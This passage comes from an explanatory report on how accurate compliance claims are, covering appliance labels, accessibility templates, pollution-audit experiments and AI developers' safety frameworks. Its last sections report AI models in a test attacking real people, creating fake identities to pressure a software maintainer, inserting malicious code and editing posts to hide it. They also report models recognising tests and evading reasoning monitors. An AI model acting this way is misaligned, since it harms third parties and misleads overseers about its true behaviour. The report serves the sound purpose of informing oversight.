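| Audio and video equipment, monitors, printers | 1 of 60 models (2%) | 3 of 161 (2%) |
| Refrigerators, freezers, clothes washers, dishwashers, room air conditioners | 24 of 220 (11%) | At most 6 of 172 (3%) |
| Bulbs, light fixtures, decorative lights | No comparable test | 45 of 132 (34%) |

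The figures for electronics did not change, probably because makers' own claims were already accurate. The figures for appliances improved, but DOE counted referrals before the reform and EPA counted disqualifications after it, so part of the improvement may come from the change in measure. Any real improvement may have come from outside certifiers catching bad figures before the label went on, or from makers taking more care because they expected a test, but the data don't show which.

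Lighting did far worse than anything else. The 34 percent figure is inexact because some models that EPA disqualified in 2023 had failed in earlier years, and tests of bulb life can take a long time. But ENERGY STAR itself describes the disqualification rates for bulbs as disproportionate. This is surprising because a laboratory requirement had stopped GAO's fake bulb in 2010. A laboratory can show that a bulb exists and that the tested units met the specification, but the factory may make later batches less carefully.

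From 2013, when a compact fluorescent model failed, EPA required more testing of other models from the same factories and evidence of better quality control in manufacturing. The disqualification rate for those bulbs then "decreased meaningfully", according to ENERGY STAR's archive.

### The accessibility template

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act sets accessibility standards for the software and websites that federal agencies buy, so that people with disabilities can use them. A screen reader, for example, reads a page aloud to a blind user and can describe an image only if the page's code includes a text description. Vendors report how far their products meet the standards on a self-attestation form developed by a technology trade group, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT). For each checkpoint in the standards, the vendor states whether the product complies fully, partly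 or not at all, or whether the checkpoint does not apply.

DeLancey (2015), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation*, compared 17 library vendors' VPATs with automated scans of their products. DeLancey, a librarian at Western Kentucky University, scanned the main page, a page of search results and a full article in each database. The software could check 189 of the 272 checkpoints without human judgment. DeLancey counted a VPAT entry as wrong if the vendor claimed full compliance or said the checkpoint did not apply, but the scan found a fault. Researchers reviewed each fault by hand to rule out software errors.

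By that measure, 37 of the 189 entries (19.6 percent) were wrong, and 16 of the 17 VPATs contained at least one discrepancy. The second figure is crude in the same way as the Pentagon audits' 19 failures out of 19.

The 19.6 percent figure understates the problem in one respect, because it is a share of all the entries the scan could check, including those where the vendor admitted a fault. Among claims of full compliance, the error rate was much higher on some checkpoints. Six of the nine vendors that said all their images had text descriptions were wrong, as were at least 11 of the 12 that said their online forms were fully accessible. At least 11 vendors wrongly said that their frames, which are separate panels within a page, had the required titles or that they used no frames. These three checkpoints account for at least 28 of the 37 errors.

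DeLancey thought the error rate would probably have been higher if the researchers had also checked the other 83 entries by hand. The rate would have risen only if more than 19.6 percent of those entries were wrong, and it would have fallen to 14 percent if all 83 were right. The scans also covered only three pages of each product and found no video or audio to check, so they probably missed some faults.

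The errors look more like ignorance than deceit. Vendors admitted many faults. They claimed full compliance on 64 percent of the checkpoints that they considered applicable and partial compliance on another 24 percent, and almost half of the vendors with multimedia content said that it did not comply at all. One vendor said it met the requirement to let users skip repeated navigation links because its pages "can be bookmarked", which is irrelevant. Some vendors marked themselves non-compliant with a rule about text-only pages that did not apply to them. Another vendor said it had no image maps, which are pictures with clickable regions, but apologized and promised a correction when the library pointed one out.

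The sample may make vendors look better than they were. Only one of the 17 had published its VPAT. Nine sent theirs within a week of being asked, but another took nine months, and one had sent nothing after ten months. One vendor refused to let the library scan its product. Vendors that ignore such requests probably know less about their products' accessibility than those that answer, and the study could not check VPATs it never received.

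VPATs can also go out of date. O'Reilly (2020), a librarian at Wichita State University, observes that vendors often replace simple database interfaces with more elaborate ones designed without considering people who use assistive technology.

Even an accurate VPAT would not prove that people with disabilities can use the product. DeLancey cites a finding by Rømen and Svanæs (2012) that applying a newer international standard would have missed more than two-thirds of the website problems that disabled users identified. DeLancey recommends an open repository of vendors' documents and test results, so that each library would not have to repeat the work. From 2015 to 2019 the Big Ten Academic Alliance, a group of US universities, commissioned detailed reviews of library databases and published the results.

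### What each kind of test measures

The number of false labels in a program depends on how many false applications vendors submit and what share of them the program approves. GAO's undercover test measured only the share approved, which was 75 percent. If that rate applied generally, 40 false applications would have produced 30 false labels and 4,000 would have produced 3,000, but GAO did not measure how many false applications vendors submitted.

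A product test measures the result of both together, but only for products the tester can get. If most vendors are honest and competent, it can therefore show a low error rate even in a program that checks nothing, as the EPA auditors' test of electronics did. That rate might not last if the label became more valuable, because nothing would stop dishonest vendors from using it. A product test can also show a high error rate where nobody is lying, as DeLancey's seems to have done.

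Makers can also prepare a product for a test they know about, as the health record companies allegedly did. GAO noted in 2010 that some appliances' computer controls could be used to manipulate energy tests. Testers cannot prevent this by buying the product in a shop if the appliance can detect test conditions.

Investigators could use GAO's method to test security claims. They could invent a software company, hire an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report, describe controls the company did not have and see whether the firm signed. This would test how carefully the auditor checks, though the investigators would need a convincing system for the auditor to inspect. They would learn much less by testing defense contractors' self-assessed scores this way, because the Pentagon already says it has low confidence in them.

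The product tests are harder to copy for contractors' networks. Refrigerators of the same model are much alike, so testing a few gives evidence about thousands, but each contractor's network is different and changes whenever someone adds a laptop or leaves the company. An outsider also needs permission to look inside the network, which gives the contractor time to prepare. Competitors helped police Energy Star by testing each other's appliances, which defense contractors cannot do with each other's networks. The appliance makers' complaints led to a 2008 agreement between DOE and LG Electronics over how to test some of LG's refrigerators.

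Outside tests of security claims would also be less conclusive than tests of energy claims. A meter can check nearly everything an energy claim promises, but a security scan that finds no weakness may have missed one. Customers notice at once when they cannot use an inaccessible website, whereas a missing security control may cause no visible trouble for years. When a vendor sells the same software or device to many customers, a buyer can test a copy without asking the vendor. But that test covers only the product, not how the vendor protects its own systems or the customer data it holds.

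## Experiments on self-reporting and auditor pay

Audits and product tests can show how often compliance claims are wrong, but they are less useful for learning what would make the claims more accurate. Energy Star's appliance figures improved after EPA began requiring outside certification, but the agencies had also changed how they counted failures. A randomized experiment assigns firms to a new rule at random, so a large difference between the groups afterward is probably due to the rule. Economists have run such experiments on environmental compliance, where the claims come from factories and importers instead of technology vendors.

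### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have yearly outside audits. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory would have cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

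Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 small and medium plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 at random for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

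- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on surprise visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

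The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of plants from both groups. The table gives the results, calculated from the study's estimates. The figures are shares of readings because auditors measured several pollutants at each plant, which could pass on some and fail on others.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
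|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit on re-check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Minimum share of "within the limit" reports that were wrong | 34% | 8% |

The last row is a minimum because it assumes that every reading the auditors reported as over the limit really was over it.

Some of the 29-point gap may not be the auditors' fault. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder that day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. The researchers also did not choose the comparison plants for re-checking at random, but favored plants whose auditors worked under both systems. Still, the pattern of the readings suggests that auditors invented results just under the limit, which would satisfy the rule without looking suspiciously good. For airborne particles,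 auditors reported 93 percent of the comparison plants as within the limit, and 73 percent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. On re-check, only 19 percent fell in that range and 59 percent were over the limit.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant under the old system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest or more competent auditors.

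Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a modest drop relative to the differences between plants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, from 57 to 60 percent, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when a plant was less than 1.5 times over.

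#### Which change mattered

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-measured them. Re-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor.

There is some weaker evidence on individual parts. Reported pollution jumped at assigned plants at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, while the comparison group's reports stayed flat. Late in the second year, the colleges re-measured plants that hired their own auditors for the first time. Audit firms with a recently re-checked client then reported more accurately at those plants, perhaps because they realized re-checks could happen there too. Their reports on assigned plants,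 which the colleges had been re-checking for nearly two years, did not become more accurate.

Gujarat's regulator later adopted much of the system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that guidelines issued in 2015 require random assignment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that someone must double-check the auditors' work, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that auditors receive a predetermined fee. Both organizations have an interest in the study's success, since J-PAL's affiliated economists ran it and 3ie helped fund it. Adoption does not prove that the gains lasted. The researchers measured only two years and warned that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

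### Self-audits in Norway

Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, studied self-reports with no outside auditor. Until 2007, Norway's environmental agency had hardly enforced its rules on hazardous substances in goods such as toys and electronics. It then began checking the roughly 2,000 firms that imported such goods from Asia. It could reach only a fraction of them, so Telle, an economist at Statistics Norway, helped it choose at random which firms would be inspected and which would audit themselves. Similar firms got identical forms, filled in either by an inspector on a visit or by the firm alone.

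From 2008 to 2010 the agency made 114 visits and collected 420 self-audits. The visits turned up at least one violation at 54 percent of firms, but only 30 percent of the self-audits showed one. Because chance decided who got which audit, the two groups should have had about the same share of violators, and the self-audits missed about 44 percent of them. (The paper's text says 80 percent, but that is how many more violators the visits found.)

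Out of 100 self-auditing firms, 70 would have submitted a clean form when only about 46 were actually clean. At least 24 of those 70 forms, or 34 percent, would have been wrong, which matches the minimum for Gujarat's plant-hired auditors. The two studies cover different rules and firms, so the match means little, but it suggests that hiring an outside auditor does not necessarily make a claim more reliable than self-attestation.

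Telle acknowledges that some firms may have missed violations because they did not know the rules. The working paper called the gap "evasive reporting", but the published version (Telle 2013) called it "under-reporting", which fits the evidence better. The agency also did not record how serious each violation was, so a missing document may count the same as a toxic toy.

Being audited seemed to improve firms' later behavior. Officials found violations at 41 percent of firms that had not been audited the previous year and 26 percent of firms that had. An inspector's visit reduced the later violation rate by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit reduced it by 12. But most of the later checks were self-audits, so part of the drop could come from firms learning which answers avoid trouble.

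The agency also sent a random group of firms a letter saying that it would audit more importers and could report serious violations to the police. Violations were slightly more common among these firms than among the others (41 versus 33 percent), but the difference could easily be chance. Telle suspects that the agency's habit of starting with a warning weakened the letter's effect, because firms could wait until an inspector found a problem before fixing it. Some firms may also have ignored the letter, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

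Telle suggested that regulators could make self-audits more reliable at low cost by having firms hire consultants to conduct or approve them. The Gujarat results suggest that this would help little if the firms chose the consultants.

### Firms that police themselves

Studies of US firms that volunteered to police themselves are less conclusive, because the firms chose to take part. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes a working paper by Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School and the law professor Jodi Short on an EPA self-policing program. Facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators then watched them less closely. Toffel and Short found strong effects among facilities with clean records but no evidence of them among those with poor records.

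In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, a later study of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, Short and Toffel (2010) found that firms were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. Firms were also more likely to keep the commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Regulators who relax their scrutiny of volunteers may therefore remove one reason they keep their commitments. The encouraging results for volunteers probably apply only weakly to most of the security claims that public buyers receive, which are not voluntary in this sense because a vendor that declines to make them may lose the contract.

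### Who pays for supplier audits, and who does them

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often use outside auditors to check working conditions, but the auditors' certificates can be badly wrong. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to a respected labor standard a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers. Some were trapped behind locked emergency exits, which the standard forbids.

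In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories do not explain their results.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
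|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 2% more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. Graduate degrees made no clear difference, and neither did arriving unannounced.

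Nobody re-checked the factories, so the study measures how many violations auditors recorded, not how many existed. A team that reports 7 percent more violations could be more observant or stricter about trivial faults. The researchers did not assign payers or teams at random, although managers at the auditing company said it staffed teams mainly by language and availability.

An 8 percent difference is small compared with the Gujarat results. This may be because the buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so factories that paid probably had little say in who audited them. In Gujarat the plant both chose and paid the auditor, so auditors could win business by being lenient. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that letting a vendor choose its assessor does more harm than making it pay for the assessment.

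### What carries over to technology

SOC 2 accountants, FedRAMP assessors and CMMC assessors generally work for the vendors they examine, as do many auditors of AI developers. Their programs rely on safeguards similar to Gujarat's, such as accreditation that can be revoked. Those safeguards did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, but the same firms reported more accurately once their incentives changed. Checking assessors' certificates more carefully, as the Pentagon's Inspector General recommended for CMMC, would not fix the incentive problem. A large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a firm selling $480 audits, but Duflo and colleagues note that reputation did not keep reports reliable even in very concentrated US markets.

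The re-checks are the hardest part to copy in security assessments. A college could sample the same pipe with the same equipment ten days later and compare two numbers. A security assessor has to read documents, interview staff and judge whether a practice is good enough, and the network may have changed since the last visit. Experts also disagree, as the Inspector General and the Pentagon's own assessors did over inactive accounts. Basing pay on agreement with a re-checker would therefore sometimes penalize an assessor who was right. Basing it only on facts that a computer can count, such as the number of accounts without multifactor authentication, would avoid most disputes, but assessors might then neglect everything else.

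Re-checks of technology vendors would also cost more. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment. The Pentagon expected an outside assessor to charge $31,000 to assess a small defense contractor. If a re-check cost the same, re-checking 20 percent of assessments would add an average of $6,200 per assessment. With about 2,800 assessments a year, the government would need to do 560 re-checks a year, but its assessors had examined only 357 entities in total by the time of the 2024 rule.

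A much lower rate might still work, because each assessor signs many reports. If the government re-checked only 5 percent of assessments, or about 140 a year, a firm that did 30 assessments a year would have a 79 percent chance of facing at least one re-check. The same rate would deter an individual contractor much less, so using re-checks to discipline assessors is cheaper than using them to discipline vendors who assess themselves.

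Random assignment is possible but awkward because an assessor needs time to understand a complicated network and may see trade secrets or sensitive government data. For complex audits, the Gujarat researchers suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. A buyer could assign a CMMC assessor for the full three-year cycle, then change the team because returning auditors reported slightly fewer violations in the supplier study.

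The Pentagon could also look for a pattern like Gujarat's in its own database without inspecting anyone. An unusual number of scores at or just above 88, the minimum for conditional certification, would be a warning sign of inflated scores, although honest companies might also stop fixing problems once they qualify. Inspecting a random sample of contractors on each side of that minimum would help separate the two explanations.

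More accurate reports would change vendors' behavior only if buyers acted on them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the experiment, but only the plants at greatest risk of a severe penalty cut their pollution. The federal pension agency, by contrast, kept using software from vendors that admitted they could not meet every requirement. The Pentagon has promised selected government checks while outside assessments are suspended. That promise is somewhat like Norway's letter, and contractors may respond to it just as little until the inspections start.

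## AI developers' safety claims and commitments

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish many safety claims, from test results to promises about their own conduct, and public buyers now ask for some of them. Unlike defense contractors and cloud providers, which claim to meet government-written requirements, AI developers write most of their own requirements, run most of the tests and report the results themselves. When a claim stops being true, a developer can therefore change either its conduct or the requirement.

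### Where the claims appear

| Document | What the developer claims | How the claim can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System card, or model card | What tests of one model found, and which safeguards it has | The tests missed something, or the developer skipped some |
| Safety framework | Which dangers the developer tests for, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold | The developer does not follow the framework, or weakens it |
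| Public commitment | What the developer promises a government or the public | The developer does not do it |

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 shows how these documents work together. OpenAI's framework defines levels of dangerous ability and calls for stronger safeguards at higher levels. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections accordingly. Readers can see that the company applied its own procedure, but they have to trust OpenAI that the tests put the model at the right level and that the protections work.

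### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, report on what their models can do, study risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems.

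Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to December 31, 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

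The average company scored 53 percent, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did best on labeling AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent. But half of them made no image or audio models, and many of those got full marks even though the commitment did not apply to them. The eight that made such models averaged 84 percent.

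Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two must have met one each, for a total of 8 out of 48, or about 17 percent.

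These scores measure what companies disclose, not how safe their models are or whether they kept their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company with a zero may have broken its promise or kept it without disclosing that. Some secrecy about model weights is prudent. A company could also earn a point for conduct that was only partly good. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The missing 47 percent is therefore not an error rate like the ones auditors found for doctors or appliance makers. Nobody can calculate such a rate for the 2023 commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them and worded some too vaguely to test.

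### Scoring the safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which included a promise to set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Four more signed later. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve that have. By that count, 60 percent of the 20 signatories kept the simplest part of the promise.

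Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best clause from each of its rivals would have scored 54 percent. The researchers disclose that they work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

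The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices, but they also reflect vague wording. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A promise only to consider a pause is very hard to break. The judge in the SEC's case against SolarWinds similarly found general boasts about security too vague for investors to rely on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that companies have set their danger thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, which also makes the thresholds hard to compare.

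The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer and broader scoring, published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table shows the index's grades for safety frameworks beside the two earlier scores.

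| Company | White House promises with public evidence, Wang and colleagues | Text of the framework, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |
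| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The scores roughly agree on which companies disclose more, but a buyer can't use them to judge how far to believe any of those companies. Google's 77 percent and 20 percent are both fair, because one counts promises with some public evidence behind them and the other grades how detailed a single document is. Some of the index's indicators also have little to do with accuracy, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence for the time being. More importantly, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

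### Promises that change

A score applies to the version of a framework that was assessed, but developers revise these documents often. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Across eight revisions that came with an account, the reader would not have learned this for 252 of 392 material changes (64 percent). For about half of those 252, the company mentioned the general type of change, and for the rest it did not mention the change at all. The accounts failed to identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent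 of the strengthened ones.

Zhu, the only human who coded the changes, used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and the reliability checks. The models and Zhu often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64 percent figure is uncertain. They agreed much more closely on whether commitments had become weaker. Using Claude to judge Anthropic's documents is an obvious concern, but the results are not favorable to Anthropic.

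#### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to hold back a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

Zhu notes that Anthropic explained at length in its announcement why it had loosened the commitments, but it said less about the rest of the revision. Of 86 material changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Readers could not have identified 58 of the 86 from the announcement. One of those 58 ended a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without saying in the announcement where they had gone. It usually publishes a marked-up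 copy showing every edit, but it did not do so for this revision, its largest.

According to the Future of Life Institute, three competitors, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The argument for this is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. It is a serious argument, but it applied equally when the companies first made their pledges. A conditional pledge is also much harder to check, because an outsider has to judge the competitors' conduct as well as the company's own. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to pause if several well-funded companies in several countries stop together under verifiable terms. Neither has defined what would trigger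 such a pause or who would decide when to end it.

#### xAI's missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues report. A draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. The final version, which xAI released in August, no longer contained them.

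The missing card is the clearer failure, since a company may reasonably change a draft. But removing the thresholds meant that nobody could later use the framework to show that Grok 4 had exceeded one. xAI did not explain the removal. By Zhu's count, it published no explanation for any of its four framework revisions, including the August one, which made 34 material changes and weakened 17 commitments.

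### Claude Mythos 5 on the open internet

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed one of their test systems sending data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The institute was testing seven models in 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against harmful hacking to measure everything the models could do.

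AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

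Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

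The test is most useful as a check on Anthropic's earlier disclosure. On July 30, five days before AISI published its findings, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside firm. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident and said the model had relied on a false assurance that it was in a simulation without internet access. The company also used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged in an initial scan of its records and found no other cases as severe.

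Readers of those disclosures could reasonably have concluded that Claude attacked real systems only when someone had misled it about where it was. AISI's findings weaken that conclusion, because the institute had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose. Earlier AISI tests had also been reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models tested as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. Those tests covered different tasks, and the two Claude models the researchers single out were older, so the results don't contradict the later findings, but they are weak evidence of how models behave in other settings.

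In its first reply, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. At the end of August, it stressed that the model had been running without cyber safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access. This is a fair point, because customers do not get the model in that form. In October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

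AISI initially could not tell whether Mythos 5 had thought it was in a fictional scenario. In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested.

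### When a model recognizes a test

That last finding is hard to interpret because the newer models may be safer, or they may only be better at recognizing tests, an ability researchers call test awareness or evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its developer can run the tests properly, report the results honestly and still be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use. The health record companies allegedly prepared their software to pass certification, but an AI model could produce similarly misleading test results without anyone at the company intending it.

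Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 10 percent of the tasks it believes are real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 5 percent. If the next version recognizes 90 percent of the tests and is otherwise identical, the developer will measure 1 percent and can truthfully report a fivefold reduction. As long as neither version mistakes real work for a test, both will take the shortcut in 10 percent of users' tasks.

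When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it called it "our most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows what people intend. Its evidence included a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

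GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Its system card, quoted in AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make the workplace result harder to trust. Some of the improvement could come from the model recognizing more simulations. Its ability to evade monitors could also hide that awareness, because researchers often detect it by reading a model's reasoning.

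A developer could reduce the problem by reporting results separately for runs in which the model mentioned a test and runs in which it did not. In the example above, the rates would be 0 and 10 percent, and the second is the one that matters to users. This works only if the model writes down its suspicions. Test awareness also matters only if it changes what the model does, and AISI's replay suggests that Mythos 5 attacked at a similar rate when told that its target was real.

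OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, which made its good results look weaker, but a buyer who reads only the launch announcement will not see them.

### California's SB 53

Until 2026, a US developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked bad publicity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1 of that year. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

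SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's revenue threshold. Triple damages under the False Claims Act, by contrast, grow with the government's loss. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists the reduction along with other concessions. Lawmakers exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. They also let developers send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of risk assessments for internally used models instead of publishing the assessments.

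The good-faith exemption is sensible, since a law that punished honest errors would discourage developers from publishing anything specific. The exemption probably also covers a developer whose tests were misleading because the model recognized that it was being tested. A state lawyer would have to show that the developer had reason to distrust its results. The warnings in a system card might help either side, because they show that the developer knew about the problem but also that it told the public.

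Insiders may be the best source of evidence, as they were in most of the cybersecurity settlements. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage AI risks from retaliation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Once an employee makes a showing of retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. But lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, and unlike under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers do not get a share of the penalty.

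#### The first alleged breach

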